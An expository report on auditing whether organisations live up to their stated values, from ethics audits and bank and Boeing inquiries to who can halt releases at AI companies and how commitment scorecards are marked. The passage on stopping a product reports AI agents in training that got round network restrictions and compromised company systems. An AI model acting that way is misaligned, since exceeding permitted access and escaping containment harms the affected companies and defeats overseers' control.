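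The law varies by country and by method. American courts have protected some testers. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester who received false information about available flats could sue, even though she had not intended to rent one. In 2020 a federal court found that researchers would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking a website's terms of service to look for discrimination. But when two television reporters used false résumés to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and filmed secretly there, an appeals court held in 1999 that they had trespassed and breached their duty of loyalty. The damages were only $2, but they could be higher in another case. Sending in a tester as a customer is generally safer legally than sending one in as an employee. Recording conversations may require everyone's consent.

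### From small decisions to large ones

Nearly all these experiments concern students, recruiters, sales staff or other people making small decisions. Researchers cannot present a board with a fictitious merger as if it were real, and directors who delay a product know that shareholders and journalists may scrutinise the choice. In one of the few experiments with senior people, in 1996, Arthur Brief and colleagues had executives and financial controllers, among others, make simulated decisions about a company's accounts. They found that a code of conduct had no significant effect on fraudulent reporting, but no participant stood to lose a bonus over these decisions.

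Executives could differ in either direction. They often wrote the value, and may care about it more than a recruiter who has never read it. But they face much larger temptations. A company whose sales staff turn down a forbidden contract worth $5,000 might still accept one worth $50 million.

Even so, a failure by junior staff may reflect poor training rather than what the leadership would choose. An auditor can investigate this by giving the results to senior managers and checking what they do next. Fixing the problem might mean changing sales targets, paying for supervision or turning away customers, so the people who declared the value have to decide whether to give up money for it.

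## Ethics audits and culture assessments

Outsiders can test how a sales desk answers an email, but they can't watch a board decide whether to delay a product. An examiner let in by the organisation or sent in by a regulator can get much closer to such decisions. An *ethics audit* is a structured examination of whether an organisation's conduct matches its declared ethical standards. A *culture assessment* is a broader examination of the habits and shared beliefs that shape how staff behave. Most examinations combine the two.

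### What an examiner can do inside an organisation

The main advantage of access is that the examiner can read the *decision record*, the documents, messages and minutes that show what people considered, who objected and why they chose an option. The examiner asks for a complete list of decisions of one kind, such as every product launch in the past three years, and chooses which ones to study. The list should include proposals that managers rejected or staff abandoned. For each decision, the examiner puts the papers in date order, lists the options staff drew up, and works out when and why managers dropped the ones they did not choose.

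Small samples can miss a problem. If managers overrode a stated value in 5% of their decisions, a random sample of 30 decisions would have a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including none of these cases. With 60 decisions, the chance falls to about 5%. Most decisions in a random sample will also be easy ones, so the examiner should separately review every case they can find where a stated value conflicted with another goal.

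Interviews can fill in what nobody wrote down. Asking managers whether the company cares about safety mostly produces their espoused theory. Examiners learn more by asking about the last time someone wanted to stop a launch, and by putting the same question to the engineer who objected, the manager who heard the objection and the director who approved the launch. Comparing the answers can reveal conflicts that a single interview would miss, such as when the director remembers a lively debate but the engineer remembers being told to drop the matter.

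Anonymous surveys reach thousands of people, including those who would not volunteer for an interview. Observers in meetings can see who speaks first, who gets interrupted and how long the chair allows for a safety item.

Budgets, bonuses, promotions and dismissals are harder to arrange for show than a speech. An examiner can check whether anyone who met a sales target by breaking a rule lost pay for it, or whether people who raised concerns were later promoted as often as their peers. Records of these decisions rarely show the motives behind them, though. For example, a safety budget may have grown only because the law changed.

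### A questionnaire for ethical culture

Muel Kaptein, who co-wrote the review of 79 studies of ethics codes, also developed the *Corporate Ethical Virtues model*, one of the best-known surveys of ethical culture. He examined 150 cases of misconduct at work to find how the organisation had contributed to each. In the resulting questionnaire, published in 2008, staff rate how far they agree with 58 statements about eight "virtues" of an organisation. The statements below are paraphrases.

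| Virtue | A statement that staff rate |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The organisation makes clear how I should handle confidential information. |
| Congruency of supervisors | My supervisor sets a good example. |
| Congruency of senior management | Senior managers would never authorise unethical conduct to meet business goals. |
| Feasibility | I am sometimes asked to act against my conscience. (Agreement lowers the score.) |
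| Supportability | People around me take the organisation's standards seriously. |
| Transparency | If a colleague breaks the rules, my manager will find out. |
| Discussability | There is enough room here to discuss unethical conduct. |
| Sanctionability | My manager would be disciplined for behaving unethically. |

Kaptein tested the questionnaire with *factor analysis*, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer similarly. An earlier version of the model had seven virtues, but staff often judged their own supervisor and the senior managers differently, so Kaptein split congruency in two. The eight groups fitted the answers well, and other researchers later found the same structure in four Finnish organisations.

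That result means staff can tell the eight virtues apart, but not that a high score predicts good conduct. In a 2011 study, Kaptein found that all of the virtues except clarity and transparency were associated with less misconduct. The result for clarity fits the earlier finding that having a code makes little difference unless someone enforces it. But the study measured misconduct by what staff said they had observed, so it shares some of the weaknesses of other questionnaire research.

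The statement about senior managers and business goals comes closest to testing a stated value, because it describes a conflict case. But most staff have never seen senior managers face such a choice and can only guess. Averages can also hide the answers of the people who know most. If 980 employees give a statement 5 out of 6 and the 20 members of the safety team give it 2, the company's average is 4.94. An examiner should look at the safety team's answers separately, although in a very small team this may reveal who said what.

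### The Commonwealth Bank inquiry

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, lists integrity, accountability, collaboration, excellence and service as its values. In August 2017 the country's financial intelligence agency sued the bank over breaches of money-laundering law. The banking regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), then appointed a panel of three, including one of its own former heads, to examine the bank's governance, accountability and culture.

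*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) used nearly every method described above. In a little over six months, the inquiry team held more than 90 interviews, reviewed more than 10,000 documents and ran focus groups with about 110 managers chosen at random. The team also sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 staff and received about 6,000 replies. It concluded that neither the bank's vision nor its values were well embedded.

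The assessors' best evidence comes from decisions they traced through the record. In April 2015 the bank's internal auditors reported that it had sold credit card insurance to about 64,000 people who were unemployed when they applied for the card. A main benefit was cover for job loss, which these customers could not claim unless they found work. The bank began asking customers in branches and by phone whether they had a job, but for online sales it only added a warning to the small print. It marked the problem as closed in February 2016. In August 2017 the securities regulator announced that the bank would refund 65,000 customers more than A$10 million in total and add checks to its online sales.

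The bank had declared its values before this decision, and its managers knew about the harm. They could have asked online customers the question they were already asking everyone else. Greed may not fully explain the delay. Senior executives told Laker and colleagues that it came largely from a dispute between the units that issued and sold the insurance, which the executive committee was reluctant to settle.

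In another case, the bank's insurance subsidiary kept using an outdated definition of a heart attack. It knew in 2012 that medical practice was changing. In 2014, when much of the market had adopted a newer definition, it reviewed the product and again left the definition unchanged. Directors and executives confirmed in interviews that they had treated this as a commercial decision and had not asked whether it was right. The documents alone could not have established this, because a discussion missing from the minutes might simply not have been written down. In March 2016, under pressure from the media, the company introduced a new definition and backdated it to May 2014. It later extended the backdating to October 2012 under pressure from regulators.

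The bank's bonus decisions are close to a before-and-after test. In early August 2017 a board committee already knew about weaknesses in the bank's money-laundering controls. It proposed cutting the top executives' short-term bonuses by 10% for collective failings, with further cuts of 10% to 25% for specific ones. After the intelligence agency announced its legal action, the board cut the bonuses to zero. The panel thought the committee had known enough before the announcement to justify larger cuts. Accountability had been a stated value all along, so the lawsuit and the publicity probably explain the difference.

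Lower down, managers had also been reluctant to punish poor handling of risk. In the 2015–16 financial year, 738 employees were rated as having only partly met the bank's risk requirements, and 62% of them lost no pay for it. None of those at general manager level or above lost any pay.

Shareholders, like managers, were an obstacle. In 2016 the board proposed to assess executives partly on the bank's values and on a new "people and community" measure. Shareholders rejected the pay report, complaining among other things that non-financial measures counted for too much and were too vague. The board responded by raising the share of the chief executive's short-term bonus tied to financial measures from 40% to 60%.

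The evidence from budgets was more favourable to the bank. Its executives always supported projects to fix risks already rated as high, and spending on risk and compliance had broadly grown. But problems usually got that rating only after auditors or APRA had criticised the bank. Finance staff who reviewed proposals asked whether the problem had led to any fines, and nobody assessed the risk of turning a project down. By late 2017 the bank had a list of 27 risk and compliance projects that it considered worthwhile but had not funded or carried out. In 2015 the board had left the budget unchanged after learning that staff had checked only 3.4% of the previous year's 885,849 customer complaints for wider problems.

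The staff survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. More than 90% of respondents agreed that their performance objectives encouraged them to manage risk well. The second question, unlike the first, described a conflict case, and only about half agreed that the bank penalised people for taking unacceptable risks when this made a sale or saved money.

APRA raised the bank's capital requirement by A$1 billion, so its weaknesses cost it money until it fixed them. The bank also signed a legally enforceable undertaking to agree a plan within 60 days, make named executives accountable for each action and appoint an independent reviewer to report every three months, as Commonwealth Bank (2018) told investors. APRA halved the extra requirement in November 2020, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced the following year that it had completed the plan. APRA (2022) removed the remaining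 A$500 million in September 2022. The regulator also asked 36 large financial institutions to assess their own risk governance. After reading National Australia Bank's assessment, APRA raised that bank's capital requirement by A$500 million.

Commonwealth Bank had A$1 billion of capital at stake, which gave it a strong reason to reform whatever its values, so the reforms are little evidence of what those values are. Completing the reform plan also doesn't show that the bank makes decisions differently. To test that, an examiner could compare decisions of the same kind, such as product reviews, from before 2018 and after 2022.

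### The expert panel on Boeing

In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. The US Congress later ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, asking among other things how well the company had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities". Part of the review concerned roughly 1,000 Boeing employees who check the company's designs and production on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing pays them, but the law requires them to act independently of the company.

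The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), draws on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. Each interview lasted at least an hour, and the Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

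The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Many employees did not know about the company's safety culture programme, and some doubted that its reporting system was anonymous. Most preferred to report problems to their own manager, but the panel couldn't verify that anyone then recorded and resolved them. A manager might also investigate a complaint from someone whose pay they decided, which made some employees afraid to report.

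Some changes existed mainly on paper. Boeing had moved the engineers who act for the FAA to new supervisors to protect them from pressure, but some rarely dealt with their new supervisor and still answered to the old one. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether such changes worked, Boeing supplied none. It measured safety training by how many people had completed a course, not by what they had learned.

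The panel also examined executive pay. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award, so executives could have done badly on safety and lost very little through that part of the formula. However, the board could also consider safety when judging individuals.

In August 2023, during the review, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The old wording ranked safety above cost and speed, so outsiders could have judged the company's decisions against it. The change removed that standard, because the new wording doesn't rank safety against anything, though a change of wording is weak evidence about conduct.

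The finding most relevant to decisions is that Boeing had detailed procedures for evaluating product safety decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions affect safety. Managers could therefore decide to close a site or speed up production without anyone assessing the effect on safety.

Boeing arranged the logistics of the review's interviews, and some interviewees mentioned that the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Confidentiality agreements kept proprietary material out of the report. Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents, and the report does not follow any decision from beginning to end. The report is good evidence that Boeing's safety system was weak, but it doesn't identify a case in which managers chose money over safety.

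The review panel had suggested giving Boeing six months to produce an action plan. The head of the FAA cut this to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2024), and Boeing delivered a plan that May. In a September update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one. Boeing also changed its bonuses for 2024, so that safety and quality measures made up 60% of the annual score in its commercial aircraft division. This is a far more substantial change than a new slogan, but Boeing made it after a panel came off one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024, when regulators, customers and investors were all demanding better quality.

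### Supervising boards in the Netherlands

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, tries to find such problems before a scandal. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began examining behaviour and culture at the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises, and hired organisational psychologists to help. A 2009 policy paper set out seven elements of an ethical culture. Several closely resemble Kaptein's virtues, including openness to discussion, leading by example, feasibility and enforcement. Another, the balancing of interests, is more directly about decisions. It concerns whether an institution identifies everyone a decision affects and gives their interests proper weight.

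A typical examination focuses on one group, often the executive board. Supervisors read its papers and minutes, send its members a questionnaire, interview them individually and sit in on a meeting. They then look for patterns that appear in more than one source. The central bank's book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) compares culture to an iceberg, with behaviour above the water, and group dynamics and shared assumptions below.

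Observation can correct a misleading record. The minutes might show that a board unanimously approved a takeover after discussing the risks, while an observer saw the chief executive speak first and in favour, two directors agree, and the head of risk put away a page of notes. Dutch supervisors have paid particular attention to dominant leaders and to boards whose members don't challenge one another, because both can keep an objection from reaching the minutes.

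Afterwards the supervisors discuss their findings with the board, expect it to address them and check on its progress. They can use formal powers if it does too little. But confidentiality rules prevent them from publishing most results by name, so outsiders can't see what a particular institution changed. Confidentiality may make an examination work better, because directors can speak without fear of publicity, but the public then has to rely on the supervisor's account of whether it worked.

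### Following declared values through one firm

Some researchers start with a company's declared values and look for them in its ordinary practices. Shapiro and Naughton (2013), in *The Expression of Espoused Humanizing Values in Organizational Practice*, studied Reell Precision Manufacturing, an American maker of hinges and clutches with about 130 employees. In its statement of values, Reell pledges to "do what is right, even when it does not seem to be profitable", and to put commitments to staff ahead of short-term profit.

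Shapiro and Naughton found these values in job descriptions, performance reviews, an annual award and the questions put to job applicants. On their own, these show only that managers made an effort to spread the values. The company's response to recessions is better evidence. In 2001 revenue fell by more than 30%. In a memo that March, the head of human resources quoted the company's declared beliefs, weighed them against its need to survive and recommended cutting wages instead of jobs. Senior executives took pay cuts of 12% to 16%, and most other staff took 7%, but the lowest paid lost nothing. Profits fell to zero, and the company laid nobody off.

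This decision comes closer to meeting all four criteria for a changed decision than anything in the Boeing or Commonwealth Bank reports. Reell had declared the value beforehand, the value ruled out layoffs, and a document from the time links the value to the decision. The conflict with commercial interest was less clear, because keeping trained staff helped the company when orders returned. Another firm might have done the same for purely financial reasons.

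An earlier case looks less impressive once the details are known. In 1974 the three founders halved their salaries instead of dismissing anyone. But the firm had only about three other employees, and one founder told the researchers that laying them all off would not have saved the firm. The founder added, "It never crossed my mind that I had any choice."

Reell made its first layoffs in 2008 and 2009. It had borrowed heavily to expand, demand had then collapsed, and its bank was threatening to foreclose. The chief executive later explained that the company should not wait until it was "two steps from bankruptcy" before cutting jobs. So Reell avoided layoffs when doing so cost it a year's profit, but not when its survival was in doubt. It then paid down debt and accepted slower growth, partly to avoid future layoffs. If managers really gave up growth for that reason, the decision may be as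 good a sign of the value as the pay cuts.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Shapiro and Naughton chose Reell because earlier research suggested that it lived up to its values, and they interviewed only four executives, one of them retired. Naughton also chaired the company's board for a monthly stipend. His position gave the researchers access to private documents, but an independent examiner might have asked harder questions. In a similar study, *From the Leader's Values to Organizational Values*, Adla, Eyquem-Renault and Gallego-Roquelaure (2020) traced a founder's values into the documents, committees and policies of a small firm, but did not observe how people there made individual moral judgments.

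### What each method can miss

| Method | What it can miss | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Conversations nobody wrote down, and papers written for an auditor | Compare minutes with messages and early drafts |
| Interviews | Honest answers from people who fear for their jobs, and the views of those who have left | Ask several ranks about the same event, and contact former staff |
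| Anonymous survey | Whether the value changed any decision | Ask about conflicts between the value and money |
| Observed meeting | Deals made beforehand, and normal behaviour if people are on their guard | Attend several meetings and read older minutes |
| Budgets, bonuses and careers | The reasons behind the figures | Read what managers wrote when they set them |

Staff may tell an examiner what they think their employer wants to hear, even in a survey. At Commonwealth Bank, staff were more likely to tell the inquiry that colleagues became defensive when challenged than to say so in the bank's own survey, which had asked a similar question. The gap was wider on this point than on any other. Perhaps staff trusted the inquiry more, but the bank's troubles had also become public by then, which may have made them more critical. Examiners paid by the organisation can have similar reasons to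 be polite.

A company that expects an audit can also produce documents for it. The panel at Boeing thought the company had written its safety manuals mainly to satisfy regulators, and that the average employee could not have learned their role from them. Such manuals would pass an audit that checked only whether they existed.

An assessment can easily overlook people who have left the organisation. Reell's 2012 survey produced average scores between 5.3 and 6.0 out of 7, but the workers the company had laid off three years earlier could not take part. Where people who object tend to resign or lose their jobs, the remaining staff may sincerely report that everyone agrees. The inquiry at Commonwealth Bank interviewed former directors and employees as well as current ones. An examiner should choose which leavers to interview from a full list, since the company is likely to suggest those who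 left on good terms.

A more basic limitation is that culture scores don't show whether stated values change decisions. A company could score well because its staff are kind and honest in everyday work, even if its board has never given up anything for its stated values. A low score doesn't show that the values are empty, because one unpopular manager or a recent pay freeze can lower scores across a department. Scores are more useful for choosing which decisions to examine. If one division scores unusually badly on whether staff can discuss problems, the examiner can take a larger sample of that division's decisions and read the objections people raised at the time.

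## Whether ethics and safety staff can stop a product

An audit has to establish who could have stopped the product, as well as whether anyone tried. An auditor can't tell from a well-argued objection in the files whether it could have changed the decision. If a product manager was free to ignore the objection, the company's commitment to safety had no effect on the launch unless that manager shared it.

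### Advice, escalation, delay and veto

People who review a product may hold any of four powers, and other people can defeat each of them.

| Power | What its holder can do | How others can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion before the decision | The decision-maker ignores it |
| Escalate | Take a disagreement to someone more senior | The senior person sides with the product team, or hears the case after the launch |
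| Delay | Hold the product for a set time or until a test is finished | The time runs out, or a manager shortens the test |
| Veto | Refuse permission to launch | Someone more senior overrules, moves or dismisses the holder |

A veto is weaker than it looks if the chief executive can dismiss the person who holds it. And if a product launches by default when reviewers miss their deadline, its developers can avoid review by submitting it late.

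Leaders sometimes have good reasons to overrule a reviewer, who may be mistaken or too cautious, but an auditor can reasonably expect them to do it openly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record who made each important decision and who overrode any warning. It also proposes that they report whether anyone has ever used a power to stop a system, or tested that power in front of independent observers. The paper cites the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

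A veto can work without being used, because developers may fix problems when they expect a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge than about how many products were stopped. If reviewers object to 40 launches in a year and developers substantially change 30 of them, the reviewers have real influence even if they never block one.

The authority to stop a product is also useless if staff learn the facts too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so even someone with an absolute veto would have had little reason to use it in June.

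### What ethics staff told researchers

Three interview studies, all from before the current race to release more capable models, asked staff what power they had. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most were "ethics owners", whose job was to get ethics considered across the company. They worked among colleagues who believed that talented engineers could judge ethical questions for themselves, that most problems had a technical solution, and that the market limited what a company could afford to do. A senior research leader said that people would skip an ethics process that looked like a roadblock, because nothing obliged them to follow it.

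For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations on four continents, mostly in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official job. Their organisations usually acted only under outside pressure, so some staff tried to create that pressure in advance by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. Several said managers listened to them because they were senior, which suggests a junior colleague with the same concern might have been ignored.

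Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve a typical company. Several groups wanted individual employees, oversight committees, board members and investors all to have a way to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule a decision to stop. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so it is unsurprising that they favoured a veto. Giving so many people an absolute veto would let one mistaken person end a useful project.

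*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the personal burden on ethics staff, based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but their managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted ethics staff only when a launch was close. One former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way". An intern had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months, made things worse because people without formal authority relied on personal relationships.

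Staff who pressed an objection took a risk, because their employers judged them on launches and revenue. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, had started a company's AI ethics work and then left it. Dave expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem near a launch, and saw no protection for anyone who reported one. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, partly because they were more likely to feel obliged to speak up.

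Some ethics workers changed products by persuasion. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". An auditor who searched that company's records for ethical language could miss those changes.

These studies may make ethics staff look weaker than they were. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so outsiders hear more about the reviewers' defeats than their successes. However, many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so their study may have missed the worst cases. None of the studies traced a disputed launch through company documents.

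*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) studies product managers, the people on the other side of these arguments, through 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management. Uncertainty and a sense that nobody in particular was responsible held product managers back, while committed leaders and organisational principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. That figure is the largest of several, and managers who care about the subject may also notice their leaders' commitment more. Many of the practices were small ones that need no one's permission, such as a team reviewing its own use of AI. These couldn't stop a launch that senior managers wanted.

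### Ethics suppression

Reviewers may also lose power while their titles and committees stay the same. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term *ethics suppression* for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, it doesn't require insincerity. A company could believe in its principles and still give its reviewers too little time or authority to apply them.

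Frimpong proposes five mechanisms:

- *Reduced escalation capacity*: reviewers can advise, but can't challenge or change a decision.
- *Temporal compression*: faster development leaves less time for review, which becomes a formality.
- *Strategic prioritisation*: leaders put speed and market position first.
- *Organisational fragmentation*: engineering, legal, policy and other teams share responsibility, so nobody is clearly accountable.
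- *Institutional visibility without operational authority*: the company publicises its ethics work but gives it little influence inside.

The evidence comes from four companies. For Google, Frimpong cites the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and argues that spreading oversight across many units weakened it. For OpenAI, the evidence is a series of resignations by safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. Meta released its Llama models quickly and often adjusted its safeguards in response to problems after release. Microsoft had a developed review system before the generative AI boom, then had to apply it while rapidly adding AI to its products.

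Frimpong admits that the study relies on public documents, that one person interpreted them, and that it includes no interviews or internal records. Frimpong selected only companies that faced strong competition and had already had a public controversy, so the study can't show that competition weakened their oversight. A company under the same pressure whose reviewers kept their power might have avoided controversy and so been left out. Frimpong concedes that conflict at Microsoft is "less visible" but still counts the company as an example of the risk, so it is hard to see what evidence from Microsoft would have counted against the theory. The fifth mechanism also comes close to restating the definition.

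Frimpong's idea is still useful because an auditor with access could test it. If it is right, reviewers at the same company should change fewer decisions when a rival is about to launch a similar product than at other times. The auditor could compare the two periods, allowing for any difference in how serious the objections were.

### Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies

At Anthropic, the best-known check on management is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. It also advises the board and management, but it has no direct power over products. To stop a launch that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with directors who would. That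 could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it would probably take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

Even the Trust's majority on the board was not secure shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant that October. If the three directors it had elected had voted against a launch and the other three for it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

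The public offering added a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, while the Trust elects most of the directors, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could already change the Trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This provision, which the page describes as a failsafe that protects stockholders, also limits how far the trustees could push a safety decision that most stockholders opposed.

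At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the specialists who assessed a model mainly advised, and others held day-to-day authority. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, which the company's leadership could reject. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks also left the final decision to internal governance bodies or senior leaders.

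OpenAI's safety committee has stronger powers on paper. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the Safety and Security Committee of its controlling nonprofit could require safeguards and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds allowed. Advice can also stop a release if leaders choose to follow it. OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 over concerns that its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A harder test would be whether the committee could halt a release that the chief executive wanted.

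OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that formal powers would survive such a clash. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board hadn't presented this as a dispute over the safety of a product, but it had clear legal authority and still couldn't enforce its decision. The same could happen at a company with a good governance grade on a scorecard such as the AI Safety Index.

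Companies can also reassign the people who do the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. Whether or not the team still exists in name, an auditor could find out who now does its work, whom they report to, and whether they can still raise objections with the same people.

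Everyone with a veto in these arrangements belongs to the company or to a body within its corporate structure. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no leading AI developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, but the evaluators would still be unable to halt a release.

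### Departures and whistleblowing

When safety staff resign in protest, outsiders glimpse arguments that companies usually keep private. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. That September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives".

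People who leave are not a random sample of staff, however, and large companies always have some unhappy former employees. Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). If a tenth of them left each year and only one leaver in a hundred publicly criticised the company's approach to safety, there would still be five critics a year. Leavers can also have several motives. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some of these former employees also mentioned personal conflicts, and the founders went on to build a competitor.

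Disagreement about AI risk is normal even among people who stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, kept working there after putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and saying the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. So someone who resigns may see the same danger as their colleagues but disagree about what to do. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' account, neither Coxon nor Hubinger describes a launch that went ahead over an objection.

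Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and the paperwork allowed it to cancel shares already earned by anyone who refused to sign. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. While these terms applied, outsiders could learn very little from former staff's silence. Public criticism was stronger evidence, because the critics had put a lot of money at risk.

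Whistleblowing is usually more informative than a resignation letter, because a whistleblower alleges a particular breach that someone else can check. For example, an investigator can use dates and documents to check whether a company tested a model for two days when its policy required two weeks, but can't do the same with a complaint that the company "has lost its way". California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law may lead to more such reports, so a rise in their number could mean that staff feel safer reporting, even if the company's behaviour hasn't changed.

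An auditor with access to personnel records can avoid some of these problems by starting with everyone who formally objected to a launch, including those who never spoke in public. Suppose 12 of 30 objectors (40%) left within a year, compared with 30 of 300 colleagues (10%) in similar jobs who hadn't objected. Ordinary turnover would be unlikely to explain that gap. The objectors might have been unhappier to begin with, so the auditor would also need to find out what happened to their objections, and whether their pay, duties or managers changed afterwards.

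## Scoring AI companies against their published commitments

Outsiders can score an AI company by comparing its promises with what it has published about keeping them, though few will ever see its personnel records or launch papers. Several organisations now produce such scorecards.

### How to make a scorecard

A commitment is usually too broad to score as a whole, so the scorers first split it into *indicators*, questions narrow enough to answer yes or no. "We will test our models for dangerous abilities" might become three indicators: whether the company's own staff tested the model, whether outsiders did, and whether the tests covered biological weapons. The scorers also decide whether to accept only the company's own documents as evidence, or news reports and leaks as well. They need a cut-off date so that they judge every company on the same period.

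They then mark each company on each indicator and write down their reasons. At least two people should do this independently, because if they often disagree, a company's score depends on who marked it. The percentage of marks on which they agree makes a scorecard look more reliable than it is, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

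kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks, secure their models against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made images and sound, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

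*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had met it, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found no documents.

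One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch process and authorised the teams to block malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team, but the scorers found no clear evidence that Adobe had empowered it. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, which would probably matter more to an auditor who wanted to know who could stop a launch, but it got 0 because the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

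The average score in the final version was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, each one point out of 30 behind the company above it. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Those one-point gaps mean little. Two of the researchers independently marked all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But if each scorer awarded a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the marks by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be only about 0.5, which statisticians usually call moderate. The whole team settled the 117 disputed marks by discussion. There were about seven of these per company, so a slightly different team could easily have ranked the top four differently.

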